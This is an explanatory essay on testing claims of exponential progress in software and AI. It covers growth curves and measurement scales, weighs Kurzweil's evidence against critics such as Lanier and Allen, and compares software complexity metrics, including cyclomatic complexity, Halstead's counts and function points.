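# Measuring software complexity and AI capability to test claims of exponential progress

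## What does it mean to say that a technology grows exponentially?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way, and so do bacteria while their food lasts. The familiar example in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is harder to say whether software and artificial intelligence (AI) improve exponentially, partly because nobody has a unit for software progress as simple as the transistor.

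Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), argues that information technology, including software, improves exponentially because each stage helps to build the next. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, replied in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that every natural exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. He wrote in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) that the rise in technological novelty may soon begin to slow.

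In the technical sense, a quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year, even if that percentage is small. In everyday speech, "exponential" just means fast, but growth of 2% a year is also exponential, with a doubling time (the time the quantity takes to become twice as large) of 35 years.

### Three growth formulas

Write x(t) for the size of the quantity at time t. Exponential growth follows the formula

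x(t) = x₀ · e^(kt)

where x₀ is the starting value, e is the constant 2.718… and k is the growth rate. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by k, and it never changes: going from 1 to 2 takes as long as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

The usual way to check for this pattern is a semi-logarithmic plot, which has time on an ordinary horizontal scale and the quantity on a logarithmic vertical scale, so that each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). The slope at any point is the percentage growth rate, so an exponential appears as a straight line, with no point where growth suddenly takes off. Modis points out that the "knee" an exponential seems to have on an ordinary graph moves when the vertical scale changes.

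The logistic curve, or S-curve, adds a limit. Growth is proportional both to the amount already achieved and to the amount still to come, which gives

x(t) = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. The date t₀ is the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half its ceiling and its growth stops speeding up. The percentage growth rate is k(1 − x/M), so it starts at almost exactly k, falls to half of k at the inflection point, and approaches zero near the ceiling. On a semi-logarithmic plot, the logistic curve starts out straight, then bends and flattens.

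Hyperbolic growth bends the other way:

x(t) = A / (D − t)

Here A is a constant and D is a date. The percentage growth rate is x/A, so it rises as the quantity grows. The doubling time is half the time left until D. With a century to go, the next doubling takes 50 years and the one after that takes 25. The formula reaches infinity at D. On a semi-logarithmic plot, the line curves upward until it is vertical.

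People do sometimes fit this formula to real data, and world population is the famous case. According to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues gathered 24 estimates of world population going back 2,000 years and reasoned that more people cooperate better, which lets the population grow faster still. Their curve reached infinity in November 2026. (Von Foerster did not really believe it would happen, as Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported.)

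The formula fit past data well. Population grew from one billion around 1800 to two billion in 1927 and four billion in 1974. A hyperbola ending in 2026 gives about 113 years for the first doubling and 50 for the second, and they actually took 127 and 47. It gives 26 years for the next doubling, which took 48 because the growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, just after the forecast came out. About 8.3 billion people were alive when the forecast date arrived. A hyperbolic formula has to fail at some point before D, but the close match with two millennia of data did not show when.

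### Why early data hide the ceiling

Kurzweil and Modis disagree mostly about the other two curves. A few lines of algebra show why these are hard to tell apart.

Long before the inflection point, the 1 in the bottom of the logistic formula is tiny beside the other term. Drop it and the formula becomes a pure exponential, E(t) = M · e^(k(t − t₀)). This is the logistic curve's own early exponential, the path it would have followed with no ceiling. In terms of E, the full logistic formula is x = E / (1 + E/M). Two fractions follow from that:

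x/E = 1 / (1 + E/M)

x/M = (E/M) / (1 + E/M)

They add up to 1. So 1 − x/E = x/M, which in words is: **the logistic curve falls below its own early exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling already reached.** At 1% of the ceiling the gap is 1%. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10%. (A table in Modis's 2012 chapter has 11.1% at that point, because it divides the gap by the logistic value instead of the exponential one.)

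A quantity at a tenth of its ceiling can double only a little over three more times. But if the yearly figures are uncertain by 20% either way, its deviation from exponential growth is only half the error in any one figure. Modis thinks most readers would accept a 15% deviation as unmistakable. Modis estimates that the deviation reaches that size at 13% of the ceiling, when the quantity can still grow more than sevenfold.

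In practice, a logistic curve's bend away from exponential growth stays hidden for longer, because nobody knows the true early exponential and an analyst has to fit one to the data. The fitted exponential grows slightly more slowly than the true one, which hides part of the bend. Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative oil production in the United States about as well as a logistic curve from 1859 to 1951, by which time production had reached around 20% of the logistic curve's fitted ceiling.

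More data help if the errors in different years are independent, because such errors average out. The essay *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* concedes that enough data points will eventually distinguish an exponential from a sigmoid. But more data won't correct an error that runs through the whole series, such as a bad counting rule.

A worse problem is that a process with a ceiling need not follow the logistic formula. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct a family of curves that grow purely exponentially up to half the ceiling and slow only after that. They draw four, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four are identical below half the lowest ceiling, so even perfect measurements in that range could not distinguish them. The same can happen with a real technology. Its first buyers are enthusiasts, and if later buyers behave differently,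 sales to enthusiasts give no information about where sales will stop.

Simulations show that early data constrain the ceiling of a growth curve poorly. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, generated artificial epidemics with a final size of 20,000 cases, added random noise, and fitted a generalised logistic curve to longer and longer stretches of each one, 500 times over. The data constrained the final size less than any other parameter. In the noisier runs, its uncertainty could grow as the epidemic began to slow, and it shrank sharply only once the data extended past the peak in new cases, which is the inflection point of the cumulative count.

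If the data cover about half of an S-curve and each point is uncertain by 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by 20% at 95% confidence, according to Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*. That uncertainty is tolerable, but the figure assumes that the data already cover half the curve and that the curve is logistic.

The errors also tend to be underestimates. Modis warns that fitting programs generally put the ceiling too low, and corrects for this by running several fits and keeping the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates of the ceiling tend to drift towards twice the current level, with the inflection point close to the date of the estimate. They recommend treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will slow early and sharply. "Peak oil" forecasters made this error for decades, repeatedly predicting an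 imminent peak in world production while production kept rising.

Neither a straight line on a semi-logarithmic plot nor an S-curve fitted to the early part of a series shows whether growth has a ceiling. Predicting where growth will stop requires outside information about what will stop it, such as the number of people an epidemic could infect.

### What "twice as much" requires

So far x has been a quantity like barrels or people, where "twice as much" has an obvious meaning. For many measures of software and AI, it doesn't. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ratio scales from interval scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On a ratio scale, such as length or a count of eggs, zero means none, and the only change of units allowed is multiplication by a constant. On an interval scale, zero is set by convention, so one may also add a constant, and only differences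 are meaningful. Stevens's example is temperature. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, does not.

A constant percentage growth rate does not stay constant under such a shift. Take a score that doubles at each step, running 10, 20, 40, 80. If the zero is arbitrary, someone else can add 100 to every value and publish 110, 120, 140, 180, which grows by 9%, then 17%, then 29%. Both lists describe the same systems, so "exponential" has a meaning only on a ratio scale. The weaker claim that each gain is twice the one before remains true, since the gains are 10, 20 and 40 in both lists.

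Statisticians have argued over Stevens's scheme ever since. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it as a guide to which statistics a computer package should permit. The point about growth rates does not depend on that dispute, because it follows from arithmetic that adding a constant to every measurement changes the percentage growth between them.

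The choice of scale can change how growth looks, as an invented example shows. Each year, a company releases a route-planning program that can schedule twice as many delivery stops in a minute as the last one. The company tests every program on the same 100 delivery problems. Most have around 320 stops, but a few are far smaller and a few far larger. A program passes each problem that it can finish in a minute.

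| Year | Stops scheduled in a minute | Doublings since year 0 | Problems passed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 160 | 4 | 33 |
| 6 | 640 | 6 | 67 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 8 | 89 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 10 | 97 |

The number of stops grows exponentially, so its logarithm, the number of doublings, rises in a straight line. The test results follow an S-curve, with two-year gains of 8, 22, 34, 22 and 8 problems. The stops keep doubling at the same rate throughout, but anyone who saw only the test results would conclude that progress peaked around year 5 and had almost ended by year 10. The curve flattens because the test has only 100 problems, and its inflection point falls around year 5 because the test's author chose mostly medium-sized ones. With larger problems, it would come later. The test is also poor at detecting a real slowdown between years 8 and 10, because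 only 11 problems are left to pass.

The columns are all correct, but they use different types of scale. Stops are on a ratio scale. Doublings are on an interval scale because the starting year was arbitrary: year 8 has twice as many doublings as year 4 if the count begins in year 0, and three times as many if it begins in year 2. For this reason, Stevens allowed logarithms only of ratio scales. Problems passed are a count, so 66 problems are twice 33, but as a measure of *ability* they establish only the order of the programs. For even the differences to be meaningful, someone would have to show that going from 3 to 11 problems is the same increase in ability as going from 89 to 97.

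Which column measures progress depends on what the customer wants. A firm that earns money per stop will look at the first column. A firm that values every doubling about equally has seen steady, unspectacular improvement for ten years.

### Stock and rate, complexity and capability

The distinction between a stock and a rate also causes trouble when people talk about software. All the code in existence is a stock, and the code that programmers add in a year is a rate. If the stock grows exponentially and nothing is deleted, the additions grow by the same percentage each year, so it hardly matters which one is plotted. In other cases the choice matters a great deal. Suppose a company has 100 million lines of code and adds 10 million every year. The rate is constant, but the stock grows by 10% in the first year and by 5% in the year after it reaches 200 million lines. If the stock follows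 a logistic curve, the additions shrink every year after the inflection point while the stock keeps growing.

A forecast can depend on whether the curve is fitted to a quantity or to its running total. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to the running total of that revenue since the company began. A ceiling on revenue implies that the company levels off and stays large, whereas a ceiling on the running total implies that revenue must eventually fall towards zero, as it does for a single product whose market fills up. Modis called the resulting forecasts dramatically different and preferred the second. That preference rested not on the data but on the judgement that Microsoft was filling a niche that might already be half full.

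Complexity and capability are different, but writers on technological progress often conflate them. A program is more complex if it has more code, more branches, or more parts that depend on each other. Its capability is what it can do. A few lines of code can compute the digits of pi for as long as the computer keeps running, while a payroll system may need a large set of interdependent rules for tax codes and holiday pay just to run payroll. Programmers can add complexity without adding capability by piling patches on a badly designed system, and a good rewrite can reduce complexity and make the program faster. Modis uses "complexity" more broadly, for the structure and novelty of a whole society. A doubling in any one of these is not by itself evidence of a doubling in the others.

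## What did Kurzweil claim about software, and on what evidence?

Kurzweil bases his claim about software on a general theory of technology, the law of accelerating returns, and on a handful of comparisons between old and new programs. He set out the theory in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so its "returns", such as speed and cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which he thinks makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially.

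Two equations capture the basic feedback. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes V for the power of computation (calculations per second per unit of cost) and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that power is a linear function of knowledge, in the simplest case V = aW, and that knowledge accumulates. If it accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, then

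dW/dt = bV, and therefore dV/dt = ab · V

where a and b are constants. This is exponential growth with k = ab. Most of the work is done by the assumption that a computer twice as powerful adds to knowledge twice as fast, however much people already know. And V is a measure of hardware. Kurzweil says that similar formulas hold for other information technologies and for knowledge of human intelligence, which he regards as a primary source of software for AI.

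Kurzweil offered much more data on hardware than on software. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, as in hyperbolic growth, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

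### The cascade of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies have limits. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), he describes the history of computing as a "cascade" of S-curves. Each technology grows exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and pressure to find a replacement builds as the limit approaches. When engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further, transistors replaced them. He counts five such technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

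Whether a cascade produces steady exponential growth depends on how much each new technology raises the performance ceiling and how soon it takes over. Suppose each technology has a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the last, and a new one takes over every 15 years. Performance then doubles every 18 months on average. If the next replacement takes 30 years, or raises the ceiling by only a factor of 32, the average doubling time over that period is three years. Pressure to innovate explains why people look for a replacement, but it doesn't guarantee that they find an equally good one on schedule.

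Kurzweil himself gives transportation as an example of a cascade that stalled. He says it is at the top of an S-curve, mainly because communication technology now meets many needs that people used to meet by travelling, but he expects new forms of transportation eventually.

He also accepts that computing as a whole has a ceiling. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimates that an ideal one-kilogram computer could perform about 10⁴² calculations per second, about 10¹⁶ times the capacity of all biological brains at the time. His disagreement with critics such as Modis is therefore about how far away the ceiling is. But the argument from physics applies only to calculations per second, and gives no ceiling or growth rate for what programmers can do with them.

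### Lanier's objection

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made this objection in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000). He agreed that computers were getting bigger and faster but denied that computer science must therefore be improving exponentially. He had also complained that software was "brittle". As Kurzweil quotes him, Lanier thought it "essentially impossible" to make computers do complex tasks reliably while keeping the software easy to modify. He added that computers often responded to a key press more slowly than they had 15 years earlier.

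Lanier also asked whether Kurzweil was choosing data points to fit the curves he wanted. He wrote that a pessimist could similarly plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and then a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down.

Kurzweil had a good answer to Lanier about hardware. He said that adding more machines to his graphs made the trend clearer, and he asked whether Lanier could imagine a 1901 calculating device with better price-performance than one from 2001. But he had no comparable collection of programs to show a trend in software.

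Kurzweil accused Lanier of relying on anecdotes and engineering frustrations about software's brittleness, but he answered with examples of his own. He said that software for landing aircraft and monitoring critically ill patients rarely breaks down, and that he knew of no plane crash caused by automated landing software. These examples refute the idea that all complex software is unreliable. But to show a trend, either man would have needed failure rates for comparable programs over many years.

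Kurzweil's answer about slow key presses is more persuasive. He blamed the delays on new features and argued that faster hardware would soon eliminate the delays if users were willing to stop adding functions. Response time is a poor measure of software progress if the program does much more work than it used to.

### The speech-recognition example

Kurzweil's most detailed figures are for speech recognition. He says that in 1985 a $5,000 package recognised 1,000 words, could not handle continuous speech, needed three hours of training on the user's voice and was fairly inaccurate. In 2000, a $50 package recognised 100,000 words in continuous speech after five minutes of training, was much more accurate and understood editing commands in natural language.

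Kurzweil gives no doubling time for this large improvement, but the figures imply several. The price fell by a factor of 100 in 15 years, which is 6.6 halvings, or one every 2.3 years. The vocabulary also grew by a factor of 100. Multiplying the two factors gives a 10,000-fold improvement and a doubling time of 1.1 years, close to Kurzweil's figure for hardware.

| What counts as improvement | Factor, 1985–2000 | Doubling time |
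|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 2.3 years |
| Price × logarithm of vocabulary | 167 | 2.0 years |
| Price × vocabulary | 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| Price × vocabulary × training time | 360,000 | 0.8 years |

Combining price and vocabulary gives the number of words per dollar, which rose from 0.2 to 2,000. This is a valid ratio scale, and it is the right measure for a buyer who values every word equally, but few buyers do. The most common 1,000 words make up a large share of ordinary speech, and most people will rarely dictate the 90,000th. A program that recognizes 100,000 words is very useful, but it is not obviously worth 100 times as much as one that recognizes 1,000.

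The logarithm in the second row is one way to give later words less weight. It corresponds to the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one word from the vocabulary, about 10 for 1,000 words and 17 for 100,000. The logarithm is no more authoritative than a simple word count. It would be better to compare packages on sale in the same year and see how much more buyers paid for a larger vocabulary. The same method could put a price on accuracy and continuous speech, which the table leaves out. Leaving them out understates the improvement, while counting every word equally probably overstates it.

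Whichever row one prefers, two dates are enough to calculate an average growth rate but not to show that the rate was constant. Exponential growth, logistic growth and a single breakthrough in 1995 could all produce the same two values.

The comparison also mixes software gains with hardware gains. If computing price-performance doubled every year, a dollar bought about 33,000 times as much computation in 2000 as in 1985; if it doubled every 18 months, the figure is about 1,000. Faster machines could therefore account for much of the improvement in what the programs did. Kurzweil knew from his own work how much speech recognition depended on hardware, and he used the growth of computing power to time his projects. In a 2024 interview, Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, he explained that he had taken up character recognition in the 1970s and speech recognition in the 1980s because speech needed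 more computation.

The fall in price may have other causes. Once a company has written a program, another copy costs very little to make, so a larger market lets it charge each customer less. To isolate the progress in software, someone would have to run the 1985 and 2000 programs on the same computer and test them on the same recordings.

### Programmer productivity

Kurzweil's only explicit growth rate for software development is an estimate from his own experience. After 40 years of writing software, he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. He attributed the productivity gains to better development tools and libraries of ready-made code. For example, he said his teams of three or four people could achieve in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least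 a year.

The illustration roughly fits the estimate. A dozen people working for a year is 144 person-months, and three or four people working for three or four months is 9 to 16 person-months, so productivity rose by a factor of 9 to 16. A six-year doubling time implies a factor of 18 over 25 years, which is plausible given that the old teams were a dozen "or more" people working for a year "or more".

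Completed objectives are also a better unit than lines of code, because a programmer who reuses a library may finish sooner while writing less. But the evidence is one experienced developer's recollection of projects he judged comparable. Four years later, Kurzweil repeated the six-year figure in *The Singularity Is Near* without adding a data series.

Even if the estimate is right, it only partly answers Lanier, because on Kurzweil's own numbers software development was improving exponentially but falling further behind hardware every year. A six-year doubling time is growth of about 12% a year, which makes programmers 16 times as productive after 24 years. Hardware that doubles every year improves by a factor of almost 17 million over the same period.

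### Program size and structure

According to Kurzweil, typical programs had thousands to tens of thousands of lines of code in the mid-1980s, while "mainstream" programs had millions in 2005. He mentions factory automation and reservation systems, and says the software for the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft, had tens of millions of lines. Growth from 10,000 lines to between one and ten million in 20 years would mean a doubling time of two to three years. However, he doesn't follow the same kind of program over time. Large organisations already had big systems in the 1980s, so comparing typical programs then with large industrial systems later can exaggerate the growth.

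Kurzweil has a different objection to the measure, which is that a long program may be "bloated with useless information". He therefore turns to cyclomatic complexity, a score based on the branches and decision points in a program. He writes that anecdotal evidence strongly suggests complexity by such measures is increasing rapidly, "although there is insufficient data to track doubling times". So he had no measurements showing that the structural complexity of software grows exponentially. Rapid growth could be exponential, but it could also be linear or the middle of an S-curve.

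The gap may matter little to Kurzweil's larger argument, that programmers could handle enough complexity to simulate the brain. He argues that the largest industrial systems were already more complex than the programs researchers used to simulate brain regions, and that they contained more information than the usable part of the human genome. If he is right, software had already passed the level of complexity he needed, and its doubling time hardly matters. But this would show only that people could manage a program that large, not that they knew how to write one that simulates the brain.

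### Where the software was supposed to come from

Kurzweil thought reverse engineering the brain was a critical source of methods for human-level AI, though not the only route to it. In 2001, he called it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within 30 years, and in 2005 he expected them within 20. His best example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. When Watts used these models as the first stage of a speech recogniser, the recogniser could pick out one speaker against background noise.

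Kurzweil relied much less on a trend in software itself. He gives examples of algorithms that became more efficient on fixed hardware, but concedes that such improvements are "less predictable" than those in hardware, because a single new algorithm can improve performance as much as years of faster chips. He then says his forecast does not depend on further gains in software efficiency, since hardware will keep accelerating.

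Kurzweil used the same reasoning to date the Singularity, a transformation of human life by machine intelligence. The research project AI Impacts explains in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that he chose the mid-2040s because he expected the computing capacity produced each year by then to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. His calculation does not include software, although AI Impacts notes that he appears elsewhere to agree that substantial software progress is necessary.

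### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized this part of the forecast in *Technology Review* in 2011. They wrote that laws that extrapolate from past progress "work until they don't". In a passage that the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints, they also argued that running existing software faster would not be enough and that someone would have to write much more capable software. They said this required a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire.

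Allen and Greaves called their main argument the "complexity brake". According to the extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), neuroscientists find more variation the closer they look at the brain, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. Allen and Greaves also thought that science advances irregularly. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reports that they pointed to unexpected discoveries, such as the brain's ability to rewire itself, and expected the complexity brake to slow attempts to build AI from scratch too.

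In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, which he had written partly to answer the charge that "software is stuck in the mud". He answered the "work until they don't" objection by repeating his cascade argument that when one technology reaches its limit, the wider trend continues with the next. He also argued that Allen and Greaves exaggerated the brain's complexity, because the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome and much of its structure repeats the same patterns.

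Kurzweil also compared technology with a gas. Physicists can't predict the path of one molecule, but they can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. He argued that individual projects are similarly unpredictable, while overall price-performance and capacity follow a smooth path. The comparison works best when progress is the sum of many small, fairly independent contributions. Software fits this description less well because, by Kurzweil's own account, one algorithm can improve performance as much as years of hardware progress.

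Can a complexity brake stop exponential growth? A small extension of Kurzweil's model helps here. Let W now stand for scientists' understanding of intelligence. Suppose research effort, including computing power, grows exponentially at rate g, while each further advance gets harder:

dW/dt = c · e^(gt) / D(W)

Here c is a constant and D(W) is the difficulty of the next advance when understanding has reached W. If difficulty rises as a power of understanding, D = W^m, then W still eventually grows exponentially, but at the slower rate g/(m + 1). With m = 1, an effort that doubles every year makes understanding double every two years. If instead each equal step in understanding multiplies the difficulty by the same factor, an exponentially growing effort makes understanding grow only linearly.

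Allen and Greaves observe that research gets harder, but they would also have to show that it gets harder fast enough to cancel the growth in effort, or that effort will stop growing. That requires records of effort and results over the same period. Kurzweil would have to show that the doubling time for what software can do stays constant or shrinks. He would need measurements from many dates, with hardware held fixed, and a rule chosen in advance for combining price, accuracy and range.

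Both sides would also need a unit of understanding or capability on a ratio scale. Without one, they can't even settle which version of the brake applies. AI Impacts similarly concluded that the claims in Allen's original article were too qualitative to evaluate, and that judging them would require more comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

### Kurzweil on software since 2024

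In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil attributes the recent breakthroughs in AI to new algorithms and large amounts of data. He cites systems that write essays and pass bar exams, and large language models (programs trained on huge quantities of text) that turn ordinary instructions into computer code. Developers built these systems without the detailed understanding of human cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary, and without Kurzweil's complete models of the brain. This is strong evidence against the 2011 article's pessimism about software, but it doesn't show how quickly software capability doubles, or whether it doubles at a steady rate.

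Kurzweil does give a figure for hardware. After inflation, a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is a doubling every 16 months, the rate he gives elsewhere in the book. The one-year doubling time he reported in 2001 would have produced a factor of about 262,000 over the same period. The two estimates use different collections of machines, so the comparison is rough. Still, he now describes the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a semi-logarithmic plot, whereas in 2001 he reported an upward curve. He also restates the law itself in terms of cost, saying that information technologies get exponentially cheaper.

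Kurzweil has been less precise about software. In Bessemer's 2024 conversation with him, the interviewer asked whether AI developers already had the right algorithms for human-level AI. He replied that they had enough computation but not enough data, and that existing algorithms could not yet handle the amount of data needed. He said better methods were appearing "every week", which indicates how often methods improved but not by how much.

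Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026) quoted Kurzweil as saying that putting language into machines is a way for humans to expand who they are, and that "it will expand exponentially". He did not name a measurable quantity.

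## How can the complexity of a program be measured?

A program's complexity can be measured in several ways. Lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead's counts are calculated from the program's text. Function points measure what the program does for its users, and description length is the length of the shortest program that could produce the same result. A rewrite can make a program more complex by one measure and less complex by another.

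### Lines of code

Counting lines is the easiest method, but the result depends on which lines are included. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of security flaws in encryption software, counted lines of C and C++ with a tool called cloc. It left out blank lines, comments and header files, which mostly hold declarations that other files use. Including header files would give a higher count for the same software.

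Consistent rules fix that problem, but the line count still depends on layout, since a programmer can write the same statement on one line or five. Copying and pasting a block also raises the count, even though it adds no new ideas.

### Cyclomatic complexity

*A Complexity Measure* (McCabe, 1976) proposed counting a program's decisions instead of its lines. McCabe, who worked at the US National Security Agency, wanted to know when a piece of software needed splitting up. Some companies set a limit of 50 lines, but McCabe pointed out that 50 lines could hold 25 IF statements in a row. Each IF doubles the number of routes through the program, so 25 of them could create 33.5 million routes.

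Counting every route doesn't work in general, because a program with a loop can have infinitely many. McCabe therefore counted only independent paths, the smallest set whose combinations give all the others. To find their number, draw the program as a graph. Each node is a block of statements that always run in sequence, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. Then

v = e − n + 2p

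where e is the number of edges, n is the number of nodes and p is the number of separate routines. For a single routine, v equals the number of conditions plus one. A test such as "if A and B" has two conditions, because a programmer could write it as one IF inside another.

McCabe suggested limiting each routine to a complexity of 10, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". He also described 24 troublesome subroutines from a graphics system, ten of which scored between 16 and 64. The project team's ranking of the subroutines by reliability closely matched their ranking by complexity. But he didn't report how long they were, so a line count might have matched the team's ranking just as well.

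### Halstead's counts

Maurice Halstead, a computer scientist at Purdue University, counted symbols. Operators are symbols that do something, such as +, = or IF, and operands are the names and numbers they act on. Write n₁ and n₂ for the number of *different* operators and operands, and N₁ and N₂ for the total number of each. Halstead's main formulas are

volume V = (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(n₁ + n₂)

difficulty D = (n₁ / 2) · (N₂ / n₂)

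effort E = D · V

Volume is the number of bits needed to write out the program if every symbol has a code of the same length. Difficulty rises with the number of distinct operators and with the average number of times each operand appears. Halstead intended his effort measure to reflect the mental work of programming, but critics have attacked the psychology behind it.

### One job, two programs

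These two functions, in the programming language Python, both give the number of days in a year. The first is compact:

```
def days(year):
    if year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0):
        return 366
    return 365
```

The second takes the rules one at a time:

```
def days(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return 366
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return 365
    if year % 4 == 0:
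        return 366
    return 365
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after division, so "year % 4 == 0" means that the year is divisible by 4.

| Measure | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 4 | 8 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Halstead volume | 90 | 90 |
| Halstead difficulty | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Halstead effort | 565 | 334 |

Both versions test three conditions, so both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. The graph of the long version has 10 edges and 8 nodes (including a final exit node), so its complexity is 10 − 8 + 2 = 4.

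The Halstead figures leave out the first line of each function and count a pair of brackets as one operator. The short version has 12 operators (8 different) and 11 operands (7 different). The long version has 13 operators (4 different) and 13 operands (7 different). The long version uses more symbols but fewer different ones, and its volume happens to be almost exactly the same. Its difficulty is lower because it doesn't use "and", "or", "!=" or brackets.

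The rewrite therefore doubles the line count and cuts Halstead's estimate of effort by 41%. The results also depend on the counting rules. If brackets are not counted, the volume of the short version is 84.

Cyclomatic complexity does rise if a programmer splits the function in two. Suppose the test for 4 stays in the original function and the other two tests move to a second one. The functions then score 2 and 3, for a total of 5, because each has its own "plus one". Breaking a program into simpler parts therefore raises the total unless it also removes duplicate code. Shepperd, in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, considered this the most important theoretical objection to the metric.

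Shepperd listed other failures of cyclomatic complexity. Adding an ELSE branch or nesting decisions more deeply doesn't change the score. A sequence of statements with no decisions scores 1, however long it is. Replacing a set of IFs with a lookup table lowers the score, though a tester still has to check the same boundary cases. Of 26 well-known rules of good programming style, only two always lowered the score when followed.

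The measure is still useful to testers. NIST (1996), the US standards institute, describes a testing method that uses it to decide how thoroughly to test the paths through a program.

### Function points

Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced function points in 1979 as a measure of size that doesn't depend on the programming language. An analyst counts a program's inputs, outputs, enquiries, internal files and links to outside files, grades each one as simple, average or complex, and adds up the standard weights for those grades. An average input scores 4, an average output 5 and an average internal file 10. A small booking program with three inputs, two outputs and one file of bookings, all average, would score 32.

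Function points come closer to measuring what a program can do, because a rewritten program that does the same job should get the same score. But the grading takes judgement, and the count largely leaves out the difficulty of the calculation between input and output, so a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence could get a very low score.

### Does cyclomatic complexity add anything to a line count?

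Researchers have argued about this for decades. Shepperd's 1988 review of the early studies found that their clearest result was a strong link between cyclomatic complexity and lines of code. In many of the studies, line counts performed better than cyclomatic complexity. The main exception was a study of 165 Unix procedures, which found a strong correlation between cyclomatic complexity and errors, but the researchers appear to have excluded every procedure without errors.

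Later work seemed to confirm the link. *Cyclomatic Complexity and Lines of Code* (Jay, Hale and colleagues, 2009) found that line counts alone predicted roughly 90% of the variation in cyclomatic complexity across languages and programming styles. *The Correlation among Software Complexity Metrics with Case Study* (2014) found about 4.3 extra lines for each extra point of complexity.

*Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) gives a similar figure of about one decision for every four executable lines in one long-established software library. The adjusted R² was 0.925, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The study compares the two measures to noisy temperature readings in Fahrenheit and Celsius. That R² may overstate the fit, because the researchers forced their line through zero, and statistics programs usually calculate R² for such lines in a way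 that makes it higher.

Landman, Vinju and Serebrenik (2014), in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, challenged the consensus with data on 17.8 million methods (small named routines) from 13,000 Java projects. They found no strong linear correlation between a method's length and its complexity. They suggested that earlier researchers had found one mainly by adding up both measures over larger units of code.

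Adding up the methods in a file can create a correlation between length and complexity that doesn't exist for individual methods. Suppose every method has ten lines, and a coin toss decides whether its cyclomatic complexity is 1 or 5. A method's length then doesn't help predict its complexity. But a file with 10 methods has 100 lines and a total complexity of around 30, and a file with 100 methods has 1,000 lines and a total of around 300. Across files of different sizes, total length and total complexity are nearly perfectly correlated.

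Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2016) followed up with a larger study of the same title, covering 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions. They found only a moderate linear correlation between cyclomatic complexity and lines of code, because the variation grew as the code got longer. They concluded that cyclomatic complexity is not redundant with lines of code.

*Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.79 between the cyclomatic complexity of a class, which is a group of related methods, and the number of methods that a call to the class could trigger. The study covered 862,517 Java classes. Size also seems to explain this correlation, because a class with more methods tends to score higher on both measures.

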